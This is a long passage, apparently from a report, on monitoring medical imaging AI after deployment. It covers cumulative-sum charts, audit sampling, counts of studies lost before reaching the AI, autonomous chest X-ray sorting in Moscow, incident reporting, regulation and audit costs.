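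Shorter periods reduce this dilution. If the inspectors drew 80 studies from the last week alone, the sample would include more than 2 studies with defects 99.7% of the time. But drawing 80 every week would mean reviewing about four times as many studies.

An easier precaution is to note the date of each defective study in the monthly sample. On average, about 27 of the 80 studies would come from the last ten days and contain three defects, while the other 53 would contain one. Such a cluster could occur by chance, but it would be a good reason to review another 50 recent studies before passing the month.

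Cook and colleagues report that the monthly failure rate of an algorithm that outlines head and neck arteries at the Mayo Clinic rose through much of 2024, after the hospital began using new CT scanners. The running average hid the problem because it stayed below 5%, which looked acceptable, and the team identified the cause only at the annual review.

### Small changes and slow drift

A daily chart with limits of three standard deviations treats each day separately. If the flag rate rises from 16% to 20% at 200 studies a day, most days will stay below the 24% limit, and it will take about 11 days on average for one to cross it. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excesses, so a small change that persists eventually triggers an alarm. For increases, the running total is

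Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − K)

Here xᵢ is today's value, μ is the baseline average, and K is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half a standard deviation. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good days cannot offset a later problem. A second total tracks decreases in the same way. The alarm sounds when either total exceeds a limit, often four standard deviations.

In this example the standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points, so K is 1.3 and the alarm limit is 10.4. Five days after the rise might look like this:

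| Day | Flag rate | Excess over 17.3% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 22% | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.7 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 21% | 3.7 | 13.5 |

The alarm sounds on day 5, although no single day comes near 24%. Detecting a rise of this size takes about five days on average. With these settings, the chart produces roughly twice as many false alarms as the ordinary one. Raising the alarm limit to five standard deviations makes false alarms rarer than on the ordinary chart and delays detection by only about a day.

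Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration and their partners have tested such charts in simulations (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*). They simulated a hospital that sends 100 CT images a day to an AI. In the first month, up to 1% of the images showed the body from the wrong angle, and in the second month 3–5% did. The ordinary chart crossed its limit on only one day, about a week after the change. The cumulative sum triggered an alarm after two days. When the researchers instead mixed children's chest X-rays into a stream of adult ones, the cumulative sum also detected the change quickly, but it had already given several false alarms.

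The method works on the AI's results too. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) applied it to the share of mammograms that an AI called negative, which can be measured without confirmed diagnoses. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations took five days to detect on average, with 293 days between false alarms.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, simulated a fall of 0.6 standard deviations in a performance measure. The chart needed about 27 days to detect the fall if the team accepted a false alarm every 404 days, and 37 days if it accepted only one every 1,251 days.

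A change in the patients can also set off the alarm. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, adjusted for this in a simulation with two commercial chest X-ray AIs. They first estimated how likely each AI was to report a finding in a patient of a given age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart then adds the following for each study:

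ln[2 / (1 + p)] if the AI reports the finding, or −ln(1 + p) if it does not

where p is the expected probability. If p is 10%, a positive result adds 0.60. If p is 40%, it adds only 0.36, because the result is less surprising.

At the one hospital trust with usable data, these charts signalled a change for three of the first AI's findings and one of the second's. Some of these signals may be false, because the team set a 5% risk of a false alarm on each chart and ran a separate chart for each AI, finding and direction of change. The team also adjusted only for age and sex, so other differences between patients could have caused a signal.

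A hospital can easily overlook slow drift if it compares each month only with the one before. Suppose a hospital takes 4,300 X-rays a month, and the flag rate starts at 16% and rises by half a percentage point a month. Each monthly rise is smaller than the usual variation between two months. After six months the total rise of three points is far too large for chance, but the hospital will see it only if it compares that month with the original baseline.

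Audits can detect a small change if the hospital combines them. If a single audit of 80 studies allows 2 defects, a service whose defect rate has risen from 1% to 3% will pass 57% of the time. Six monthly audits together cover 480 studies. If the hospital allows up to 9 defects among them, it will wrongly fail a service with 1% defects less than 3% of the time and pass one with 3% defects about 9% of the time. The hospital has to wait six months for this result, so combining audits suits faults that do little harm in the meantime.

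Adding up the flag rate over successive weeks does not solve the problem of rare misses. In the chest X-ray example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70% lowers the weekly flag rate by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. A cumulative-sum chart with the usual settings would take nearly two years on average to signal the fall, and would give a false alarm about every three years even if sensitivity had not changed.

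### Audits triggered by events

Many sudden changes follow a known event, so the hospital can reduce the delay by auditing straight after the event instead of waiting for the month to end. The College asks departments to be especially vigilant after a new AI version, a system update or a new scanner. For AI that reads tissue slides, *High Time for Pathology AI* adds changes in staining and workflow, and recommends retesting the AI before reactivation where the change warrants it.

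A new patient group or a new use should also count as an event. In Moscow, Vasilev and colleagues repeated the calibration test on the mammography service Celsus before the city's health insurance began paying for its use.

Such an audit can be very fast. A hospital with 200 studies a day could collect a sample of 80 on the first day after an update. The new version would have processed all 80, so good results from the earlier version could not mask a fault.

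If the AI itself is changing, the hospital can test it even earlier by running both versions on the same old scans. In the College's lung-nodule case, the hospital made this comparison only after discrepancies had appeared in use. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, so a trial on 20 old scans would almost certainly have revealed the difference before the update went live. A chart of the average number of nodules might not have revealed it, because extra nodules in some patients could offset missing ones in others.

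An upgrade to an X-ray machine is harder to test in advance, since the hospital cannot examine the same women twice. It could upgrade one machine first and, for a week, compare how often the AI flags images from that machine and from the others. A week would be long enough to reveal a jump as large as Grampian's, even at 20 women a day. Moscow's routine test of two studies from each new device would not reveal such a jump, although it can show that the AI is unable to process the images.

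All this depends on somebody knowing that a change has happened. The College suggests asking suppliers how they communicate updates and whether they retest performance afterwards. UK rules require hospitals to keep a register of software that helps to interpret X-ray images, including the current version and the year it was installed. A year is too imprecise to link an update to a jump in the flag rate. Because the register covers the software that interprets images, an upgrade to the X-ray machine itself, as in Grampian, might not appear in it. Reading the version number from each image header would be more reliable, because the first image from an upgraded machine could then trigger an audit automatically.

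The hospital also needs a saved baseline, including old images, the AI's scores for them and enough confirmed cases to set a new threshold. In Grampian, too few cancers were available from after the upgrade, so the developer needed 35 more to set the second threshold.

A service may be able to correct for a change without diagnoses. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated an update that made mammograms sharper, which immediately upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity. They corrected this by matching the new scores to the old ones. If 90% of the old scores were below the threshold, the correction in effect moves the threshold to the point below which 90% of the new scores fall. About 250 new cases were enough when matched to the full reference set of 3,221 old ones.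 With 500 new cases, about 1,000 old ones were enough.

A machine that examines 20 women a day would need two to three weeks to supply those 250 cases. The correction also assumes the mix of patients has stayed the same. If the AI's scores rose because more women had cancer, the correction would raise the threshold and hide the increase. The team included staff of Kheiron Medical Technologies, which made the AI in the Grampian case, so an independent test would be useful.

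To keep the baseline, a hospital has to decide on data storage before anything goes wrong. Luis and colleagues lost the AI's input and output data at their second hospital trust because the system deleted them after 30 days. A hospital with monthly audits and the same deletion rule could lose the first studies affected by a fault before anyone had reviewed them.

Some changes happen gradually and have no single date. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift in London to newer X-ray machines, differences in the patients, and human readers recalling fewer healthy women than before. These changes had accumulated over about eight years, and a hospital would not have learned of them from an update notice. A hospital therefore still needs audits on a fixed schedule, and should compare each audit's results with the original baseline as well as with the previous audit.

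## Failures that never enter the audit sample

A hospital can find faults only in the studies on the list from which it draws its audit sample, however often it audits its AI. If the list contains only studies the AI has processed, it omits every study that the AI never received or returned no result for.

Moscow sent 601,609 mammography studies to the Celsus service, which did not process 8,348 of them (1.4%). Vasilev and colleagues say only that there were "several reasons" for this. They drew the expert's monthly sample from the other 593,261 studies, so it could not have included any of the 8,348. The programme knew about them only because it had counted the studies it sent.

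About 2.7% of the processed studies were in BI-RADS categories 4 to 6, which cover suspicious findings and cancer. If the unprocessed studies were similar, more than 200 of them belonged in those categories. The programme intended the AI to replace one of two radiologists, so these women probably had one reading instead of two.

Moscow's list of defects for sampled inspection includes "no result". But the inspectors take 60 flagged and 20 unflagged studies, and a study without a result belongs to neither group, so it never enters the sample.

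### Counting the studies at each step

Comparing the studies sent with the studies processed still leaves out those that the hospital never sent. To find these as well, the hospital has to make five counts:

1. *Eligible*: studies the AI should handle, according to the hospital's procedure codes.
2. *Sent*: studies the routing software passed to the AI.
3. *Returned*: studies for which a result reached the archive.
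4. *Displayed*: results that appeared in the radiologist's image viewer.
5. *Opened*: results that a radiologist looked at.

Staff compare the counts every day or week, separately for each site and scanner. A gap between eligible scans and sent scans suggests a routing fault, and a gap between sent scans and returned results suggests a problem with the AI or the network. If radiologists don't open the results, the software may be working correctly without helping anyone.

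Some studies are missing by design, such as those that the Pennsylvania fatty-liver server was set up to reject. A hospital that doesn't record why each study is missing could easily mistake a network fault for an intentional rejection.

The count of eligible studies must not depend on the routing rule. If the hospital identifies eligible studies by the same series name that the routing software uses, renaming the series removes its studies from both the eligible count and the sent count, and the hospital appears to have sent everything.

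The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to obtain failure rates from their suppliers, but a supplier can calculate one only for studies that reached its software. The hospital has to count the eligible studies itself. The usage logs may belong to a third company that runs the platform connecting the AI to the archive, so the College also suggests asking who is responsible for producing the monitoring data.

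### A renamed scan protocol

Suppose a hospital has five CT scanners that each take 200 head scans a week. An AI checks the scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the reporting list. On Monday morning a technician renames the head protocol on scanner C, and the routing rule stops recognising its scans. The counts for that week are:

| | Scanners A, B, D and E | Scanner C | Total |
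|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sent | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Returned | 796 | 0 | 796 |
| Displayed | 796 | 0 | 796 |
| Opened | 720 | 0 | 720 |

Inspectors draw 80 of the 796 studies with results and find no defects, so they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of the 796 are defective. But 204 of the 1,000 eligible studies, or 20.4%, have no result. The flag rate would probably look normal too, since the hospital calculates it from the same 796 studies.

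The fall in the total would be obvious in this hospital, but in a group with 50 such scanners, the weekly total would fall only from 10,000 to 9,800, which is within the usual variation. Scanner C's own count would reveal the fault on the first day, because the scanner normally sends about 29 scans a day.

The loss lowers the share of all bleeds that the AI finds:

effective sensitivity = c × Se

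where c is the share of patients with the disease whose studies reach the AI, and Se is its sensitivity on the studies it processes. If Se is 90% and bleeds are equally common on all five scanners, the effective sensitivity is 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. If scanner C is in the emergency department and takes half of all the scans with bleeding, it is only 45%. A test of the AI's accuracy on processed studies would give 90% in both cases.

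The inspectors could instead draw their sample from the list of eligible studies. On average, 16 of the 80 would then have no result, and the month would fail Moscow's limit of 8 about 99% of the time. But a sample would not reliably reveal a smaller loss. At the 1.4% rate in the Celsus data, it would contain about one unprocessed study. Counting the missing results covers every study and needs no expert, so it works better for both large and small losses.

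### Test cases on a schedule

Counts show that a result came back, but the result may be wrong. To check for this, a hospital can regularly run a test case, a study whose correct output it already knows.

The Mayo Clinic's leukaemia laboratory runs a test file at the start of each user's shift. Seheult and colleagues explain that the file goes through both the AI's sorting of the cells and the step in which a technologist reviews and saves the result. The system then calculates a *hash* of the output, a short code that changes if the file's contents change, and compares it with the code from validation. If the two differ, the system alerts staff, who can look for the cause before analysing any patient's sample. Because the test runs on each user's workstation, it can also reveal a wrong setting on a single computer.

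An exact match shows that the software still does what it did at validation, including any mistakes it made then. An AI that missed a rare lymphoma at validation could pass this test every morning while still missing it.

Where the test case enters the system also matters. In the CT example, the test will pass if staff load a stored scan directly onto the AI server or send it through the archive under the old protocol name, even though scanner C's patients get no results. They would find the fault by scanning a phantom on scanner C with its current protocol, since that scan would never reach the AI. But an ordinary phantom has no haemorrhage, so the hospital also needs stored scans of real patients to check that the AI still detects bleeding.

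Intermittent faults can fall between tests. If a network problem blocks results for one hour a day at a random time, tests at the start of each of three daily shifts will detect it on only about one day in eight. The daily counts would show the missing results every day.

### Patients the AI was not designed for

In the Royal College of Radiologists' example of a child whose head CT report came hours late because the AI was not designed for children, the scan showed a brain haemorrhage. Adults and children shared one reporting list, which made it hard to tell them apart. (The College calls the case hypothetical, although the same appendix also refers to an anonymised clinical example.)

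The five counts would show nothing wrong here, because no child is eligible for an AI designed for adults. The hospital should also count the patients it excludes and measure how long they wait for a report. In the College's example, the department kept the AI for adults but changed its reporting system to put every child's head CT at the top of the list. The College also recommends that radiographers tell radiologists directly about critical findings, so that the patient's safety doesn't depend on the AI alone.

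A hospital may not know which patients to exclude. The College cites research in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices, and advises hospitals to have the vendor confirm in writing which patients it has validated the AI for.

The AI may be more dangerous when it accepts an unsuitable scan and returns a normal-looking result. The College describes a 2022 warning from its American counterpart about an AI tool that failed to detect bleeding inside a child's skull. If 1% of a hospital's scans are of children, a random sample of 80 will include no children 45% of the time. Searching the AI's log for patients outside the approved age range would be quicker and find them all.

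Age limits do not help when an eligible patient has an unexpected disease. The Mayo laboratory trained its AI on samples from 202 patients treated for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. The AI labelled 96% of the abnormal cells as normal in the validation sample from a patient with mantle cell lymphoma. An expert recognised the abnormal cells, and a genetic test supported the diagnosis of lymphoma.

The laboratory's random audit covers only negative reports. In routine use, if the technologist had corrected such a case, the report would be positive and the audit would not include it. Checking the inputs for unusual samples may help. The laboratory also records how its technologists reclassify the AI's cells, which would show the error clearly, but it has not yet set a level of corrections at which staff must act.

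### When no radiologist reads the normal X-rays

The technologists can correct the AI's mistakes because they review every sample. If an AI reports normal chest X-rays by itself, nobody reviews them. In a 2026 analysis of this proposal for the UK, Nash and colleagues warn that hospitals would lose their usual discrepancy audits, because there would be no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. They suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI classified as normal. UK rules do not yet permit fully autonomous reporting, because a human must sign off each report.

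The hospital should mix these X-rays into the radiologists' ordinary work, with the AI's result hidden so that it can't sway them. Mixing them in would also help with another of Nash and colleagues' concerns, that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may become less certain of what normal looks like.

The radiologist also needs the referral, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. And the hospital has to define "normal" before it can count errors. Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition, so one hospital might count a healed rib fracture as a miss and another might not.

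In a Moscow test of autonomous sorting, three AI services classified 54.8% of 575,549 preventive chest examinations as normal. Clinically significant errors occurred in 0.05% of all the examinations, according to Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*. *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts found abnormalities in 411 of the 315,491 examinations classified as normal. Of these misses, 290 were clinically significant, according to *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans* (Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy, 2025). The other 121 were mostly healed fractures and calcified spots.

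The published error rates, 0.071% for all misses and 0.05% for significant ones, are shares of all 575,549 examinations. The AI called 315,491 of these normal, and the relevant rates for those patients are 0.13% for all misses (411) and 0.09% for significant ones (290). These rates are minimums unless the experts re-read every examination in that group. If they re-read a random tenth, 411 misses would imply about 4,100 in total.

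Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of such software. Only two were prospective, and Moscow's was the only large one carried out under real-world conditions. The miss rates below come from the counts in the review for the three largest studies:

| | X-rays | AI called normal | Misses among these | Miss rate | Sensitivity |
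|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, preventive check-ups | 575,549 | 315,491 | 290 | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 936,252 | 749 | 0.08% | 96.2% |
| India, several sites | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 0.10% | 66.7% |

The miss rates among AI-normal X-rays are almost the same, but the Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Its miss rate was low because very few of the X-rays were abnormal. A hospital therefore cannot work out the AI's sensitivity from a random sample of AI-normal X-rays alone. It also needs to know how many flagged X-rays were truly abnormal, which it can learn from the radiologists who read them.

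Moscow's sensitivity of 99.9% depends on the review counting all 260,058 flagged examinations as truly abnormal. This is hard to believe, because the programme had set the services to maximum sensitivity without regard to specificity. If 1.5% of the examinations were abnormal, as in the Emirates, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of 96.6%. Moscow's definition of abnormal included harmless changes due to age, so the true sensitivity could be higher than that.

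Some of the Moscow patients should not have been in the autonomous group. The sorting was meant for preventive check-ups, but 161 of the 188 patients with missed infiltrates (dense patches in the lung, often from infection) had signs of acute respiratory illness. One was a 28-year-old with a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in the right lung, whose X-ray showed a shadow 103 mm across. Bazhin and colleagues say that such patients should have a diagnostic X-ray instead, which would keep them out of the autonomous group. Their analysis excluded examinations without an AI result, so it cannot show how many there were.

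A second AI could check the first one's normal results. Bazhin and colleagues tested this on the 411 known misses. One service re-read 358 X-rays that its two competitors had missed and recognised 130 of them as abnormal. But when one of those competitors re-read the 53 that this service had missed, it missed all of them too. Because two services can miss the same abnormalities, radiologists would still need to read a random sample. At Moscow's miss rate, even 1,000 X-rays would contain only about one significant miss. The team also estimates that a second AI would make the sorting 15–20% less efficient, because fewer X-rays would count as normal.

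Much less is known about monitoring after the trial. HealthManagement's 2026 account of the Moscow service says that the service's accuracy in identifying normal X-rays "approaches 100%" but does not mention regular re-reading of those X-rays. Bazhin and colleagues want monitoring to continue during routine use, with contracts that allow the health authority to suspend a service if its quality falls critically.

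It is also unclear how independently the AI has worked. According to HealthManagement, its reports on X-rays it judged normal have gone straight into patients' records since May 2024. But Bazhin and colleagues write that radiologists had interpreted the examinations in their study and that the AI's results did not affect care, although this may refer only to the experiment with the second AI. If radiologists did read the normal X-rays during the trial, their reports could have been used to find the AI's misses, and a fully autonomous service would have no such reports.

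### Incident reports as a safety net

Hospitals also rely on staff to report problems. The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to report adverse incidents to the UK medicines and devices regulator, whether or not the vendor does. Its definition covers events that caused or almost caused an injury, or affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Such reports do reveal harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm, 9% described consequences for care delivery and 4% described near misses. They also cite two 2026 studies. One found that 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (4.8%) had been recalled. The other found that 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates, and linked adverse events and recalls to software defects.

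None of these figures is a rate of harm to patients. The 16% is a share of reports, and a rate would require the number of patients whose studies the devices had processed. Suppose hospitals file ten reports about a product that has processed a million studies and four about one that has processed 100,000. The second product has four times the reporting rate, 40 per million instead of 10. Reporting systems do not collect the number of studies, so nobody can make this comparison from the reports alone. The recall figure also counts products regardless of how many patients they affect, and a manufacturer that looks harder for faults may recall more of its products.

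The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of incidents. Nash and colleagues expect incident reporting to be insufficient for autonomous AI because staff report so few problems with medical devices. Staff are especially unlikely to report silent failures. A radiologist who sees no mark on a scan from scanner C may assume that the AI found nothing. If an autonomous AI misses a tumour, the first person to suspect an error may be a doctor who sees the patient months later and doesn't know that an AI wrote the X-ray report. Nash and colleagues therefore want X-ray reports written by autonomous AI to be labelled as such.

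A systematic review of cases can measure how often a model gives harmful advice. In 16 Kenyan clinics, reviewers examined 1,469 consultations in which a language model had advised the clinician, and judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). The final records included 67 of these harmful recommendations. Harmful advice may not lead to injury. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events attributed to the AI.

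A single incident report is still a good reason to start a search. If one radiologist reports a missing result from scanner C, the hospital can look up every scan from that machine since its last result. It will find about 200 for each week of the fault, and can then have radiologists read any that are still waiting for a report. The supplier needs the software version, the device identifier and the error logs to check for the same fault elsewhere. The College suggests that hospitals ask suppliers whether they collect incidents from all their sites and share them with customers.

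## Who should do the monitoring, and what it costs

Who should monitor an AI service depends on which kind of fault is the greater worry and on who has the time. No supplier could have known that a technician had renamed the head protocol on scanner C, because the missing scans never reached its software. But a coding error in a new version affects every hospital that installs that version, and the supplier can find the error first.

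### Hospital, manufacturer or shared body

Only the hospital knows which patients it scanned, whether the radiologists opened the AI's results, and what the patients turned out to have. It also owes those patients a duty of care. The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted hospitals and suppliers to share the monitoring, but several thought hospitals should do more of it. One said that suppliers could not be left to "mark their own homework".

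Local checks can also produce results that you would not expect from a supplier's brochure. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* (2026) reports on a German comparison of three commercial AI tools that detect lung nodules and classify them as benign or malignant. The study covered 152 patients whose nodules had a tissue diagnosis. The tools generally detected the nodules well but differed considerably in how they classified them. In some subgroups they had false negative rates of 70–100%, although those subgroups were too small for the exact rates to mean much.

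The manufacturer knows the software, can fix it, and may receive error reports from hundreds of hospitals. It also has a commercial reason to monitor. Hugh Harvey, founder of the British firm Hardian Health, told the same conference that manufacturers who fail to collect performance data risk losing the CE mark they need to sell a device in the European Union. But the manufacturer gains little from finding faults that its customers have not noticed, and it cannot calculate sensitivity unless hospitals send it their diagnoses. One American radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the supplier had offered no advice on monitoring and no way to give feedback.

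A regional or national body, such as Moscow's central testing centre, can be independent of both and has far more cases than a single hospital. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month and 1% of the patients have lung cancer. To detect a fall in the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 85%, with the customary limits on the risks of a false alarm and a missed fall, the hospital would need about 360 confirmed cancers, which would take three years to collect. Ten such hospitals together would collect them in less than four months.

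A shared body that pools results from several hospitals can measure accuracy well, but it is bad at finding local faults, such as a renamed protocol at one hospital, because the other hospitals' results dilute them.

British radiologists disagreed about how far to centralise oversight of AI. One wanted regional imaging networks to do it, to avoid overstretching individual hospital trusts. Another warned that a regional body's instructions may not be useful in a particular trust.

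### What the law requires

In Great Britain, the manufacturer has to maintain a surveillance system throughout the device's lifetime, in proportion to its risk. The regulations that strengthened this duty took effect on 16 June 2025. (The Royal College of Radiologists gives 1 October 2024, which is when a separate rule for hospitals began.)

The rule for hospitals requires the software register mentioned earlier. Each entry must give the company, the brand name, the year of the original installation, the current version and the year that version went into use. The rule covers only software for images made with ionising radiation, which leaves out AI for MRI and ultrasound, though the College suggests listing it too. A hospital can satisfy this rule without checking any of the software's results. NHS safety standards go somewhat further by making the hospital responsible for assuring itself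 that the supplier has an adequate surveillance system.

The European Union has two overlapping laws. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) summarises both for radiologists. The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires manufacturers to collect safety and performance data throughout a device's life, report serious incidents, and look for trends in less serious ones.

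The newer AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyse performance data systematically. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to use the AI as instructed, assign people to oversee it, watch for unexpected behaviour, report incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

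Hospitals have some time to prepare, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of national systems for assessing products. Systems already on the market before the 2028 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Even those systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for manufacturers' monitoring plans.

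Even the 2028 date is uncertain. The amendment removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules but kept medical devices in, which Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls unfortunate. The Commission had proposed removing medical devices too in December 2025, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament's public health committee has since endorsed most of the wider reform that contains this proposal, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. If the proposal became law, Articles 26 and 72 would no longer apply to medical AI. The manufacturer would still have duties under the Medical Device Regulation, but the hospital would lose the clearest statement of what it must do.

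In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the manufacturer. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but this creates no duties. The FDA's final guidance on *predetermined change control plans* has a more immediate effect on hospitals. A manufacturer can now have a plan for future modifications authorised in advance, then make those modifications without a new submission. Hospitals that receive federal money also have a legal reason to compare results between groups of patients, because the Affordable Care Act forbids them to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability.

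The Eurasian Economic Union's rule is the most specific about timing. Zinchenko and colleagues explain that it requires annual surveillance for the first three years after registration, even if nobody has reported a problem. The manufacturer has to write the surveillance plan while still developing the product. But three years is short compared with the eight or so over which the London mammography services drifted.

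None of these laws tells a hospital how many studies to review or how many defects to tolerate.

### What radiologists do

Chow and colleagues approached 36 radiologists who had experience of AI or an interest in it, and interviewed 16 of them between April and June 2024. Ten worked in Europe and six in the US. Because ten of the 16 were not yet monitoring their AI, much of what the radiologists said about methods came from tests before launch. Radiologists with no interest in AI probably monitor it even less, although practice may have changed since 2024.

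The interviewees described several ways to collect errors that took little effort, besides comparing results with reports by hand. Some departments had a folder in the image archive where radiologists could save doubtful cases. Others used QR codes that opened a feedback form, or sent anonymised studies to the supplier. At one site, radiologists added a standard code to each chest X-ray report so that staff could compare it with the AI's result. Adding the code takes a few seconds per report and avoids the labelling errors that language models make. For software that measures organs, staff corrected the measurements and discussed the corrections at local meetings. Two radiologists surveyed colleagues and patients. Only one interviewee, in the US, used software to extract diagnoses from the reports.

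The most common obstacle was a lack of time and money. One radiologist had done the work unpaid, without having the time recognised. Hospitals' rules on data sharing sometimes kept suppliers from seeing the data they needed. Records of patients' ethnicity were often too incomplete to check for bias. Nobody had defined an "AI adverse event", so one radiologist did not know what to report to the supplier. Some British trusts had no AI committee, or did not know who should sit on one.

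Many radiologists don't know the rules either. Cuocolo and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology in which only 29% of respondents who used AI devices, and 10% of those who did not, considered themselves familiar with the regulation and surveillance of medical devices.

### What an 80-study audit costs

The time an audit takes depends mainly on what the reviewer has to decide. Suppose checking a study against a list of technical defects takes 2 minutes, and reading it afresh and then scoring the AI's result takes 6. Real times vary widely, since a chest X-ray is much quicker to read than a CT scan with hundreds of images. In the last row of the table, two experts read every study separately and a third settles the 10% on which they disagree.

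| Monthly audit of 80 studies | One AI service | Twenty AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Technical defects only | 2.7 hours | 53 hours |
| Diagnosis, one expert | 8 hours | 160 hours |
| Diagnosis, two experts and a referee | 16.8 hours | 336 hours |

Drawing the sample, writing the report and contacting the supplier might add 2 hours per service, or 40 hours for twenty, but a radiologist doesn't have to do this work. A trained radiographer could probably also do the defect check. Auditing the diagnoses of twenty services with one expert would take about a month of one radiologist's working hours.

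Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many studies the AI processes. If it saves the radiologist s minutes per study, and the audit takes t minutes for each of n sampled studies, the audit uses up all the time saved when the monthly number of studies is

N = n × t / s

If the audit covers 80 studies a month at 6 minutes each, and the tool saves half a minute per study, the time saved equals the audit time at N = 960 studies a month. A department with 50,000 chest X-rays a year would save about 35 hours a month and spend 8 of them on the audit. A specialised tool that processes 300 studies a month would save only 2.5 hours, so the same audit would take more than three times as long as the tool saves. The defect check alone would take 2.7 hours, slightly more than the saving.

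This comparison suits only tools that hospitals buy to save time. A tool that moves brain bleeds to the top of the list may save no reading time, so its audit has to be justified by the patients it protects. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the depth and frequency of checks to match the clinical risk, partly so that monitoring does not cancel out the gains in productivity. If a hospital with twenty services audited the four riskiest every month and the other sixteen every three months, one expert's reading time would fall from 160 hours a month to about 75, but a fault in one of the sixteen could go unnoticed for up to two months longer.

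Comparing every result with the clinical report can take less expert time or far more, depending on how often the two disagree. Emory's hospitals take about 4,000 head CTs a month. At the 3.3% disagreement rate in the 18-hospital study, an expert would have about 130 scans to review, which is 13 hours' work at 6 minutes each. But in the department with 50,000 chest X-rays a year, the 30.3% rate from the NHS trial would mean more than 1,200 disagreements a month, or about 126 hours of review at the same pace.

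Continuous monitoring takes the least expert time once it is running. In the earlier example of 17 algorithms, the wider control limits produced about 24 false alarms a year. If each took half a working day to investigate, that would be about 96 hours a year, or less than 6 per algorithm. The larger expense is building and maintaining the system, which requires engineers and data scientists whom many hospitals don't employ.

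### A monitoring service for several hospitals

Hospitals can share that expense through *federated monitoring*. Each hospital processes its images on its own computers and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard, so no patient's data leave the hospital. This removes one of the obstacles that the interviewed radiologists named. Small hospitals also don't need their own monitoring software.

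Luis and colleagues tested such a service, FAMOS, in a simulation at two NHS trusts, using 898 old chest X-rays at the first and 564 at the second. Results appeared on the dashboard after an average of 20 seconds. The service produced the charts of AI findings described earlier, checked for unusual images, and tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's output.

To find unusual images, the software converted each X-ray into a set of numbers and measured its distance from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had quality problems, mostly poor patient positioning. However, the team set the threshold just above the 90th percentile of the same images' distances, and a threshold set this way would flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection, whatever its quality. A hospital would need a threshold fixed from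 a baseline period to learn whether its images were getting worse.

Four readers at each trust judged 180 X-rays each over three months, in ten sessions of 18, and accepted or rejected the AI's findings on each X-ray as a whole. Acceptance stayed at about 72% at the first trust but rose from about 70% to 83% at the second, according to the team's model. No individual reader's trend crossed the control limits. The readers at the first trust were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, while those at the second were senior trainees who fitted it around their clinical duties. The trainees may have come to rely too much on the AI, or they may have learned when it was right. Without a reference diagnosis, the data can't show which.

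The simulation shows that the software can run inside two hospitals. It offers much less evidence that pooling allows comparison between hospitals, its main attraction, because the second trust's data on images and AI findings had been lost. The team also did not test whether an alarm leads staff to a real fault, and it left costs and staffing to future research. Some team members work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

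### The European recommendations

The European Society of Radiology recommends that the manufacturer supply the monitoring system and the hospital use it. Two experts drafted 13 statements, and a panel of 14 specialists voted on them in two rounds. A statement passed if at least 75% of the panel supported it. Eight passed in the first round, and four more passed after revision. Cuocolo and colleagues published the 12 statements in December 2025.

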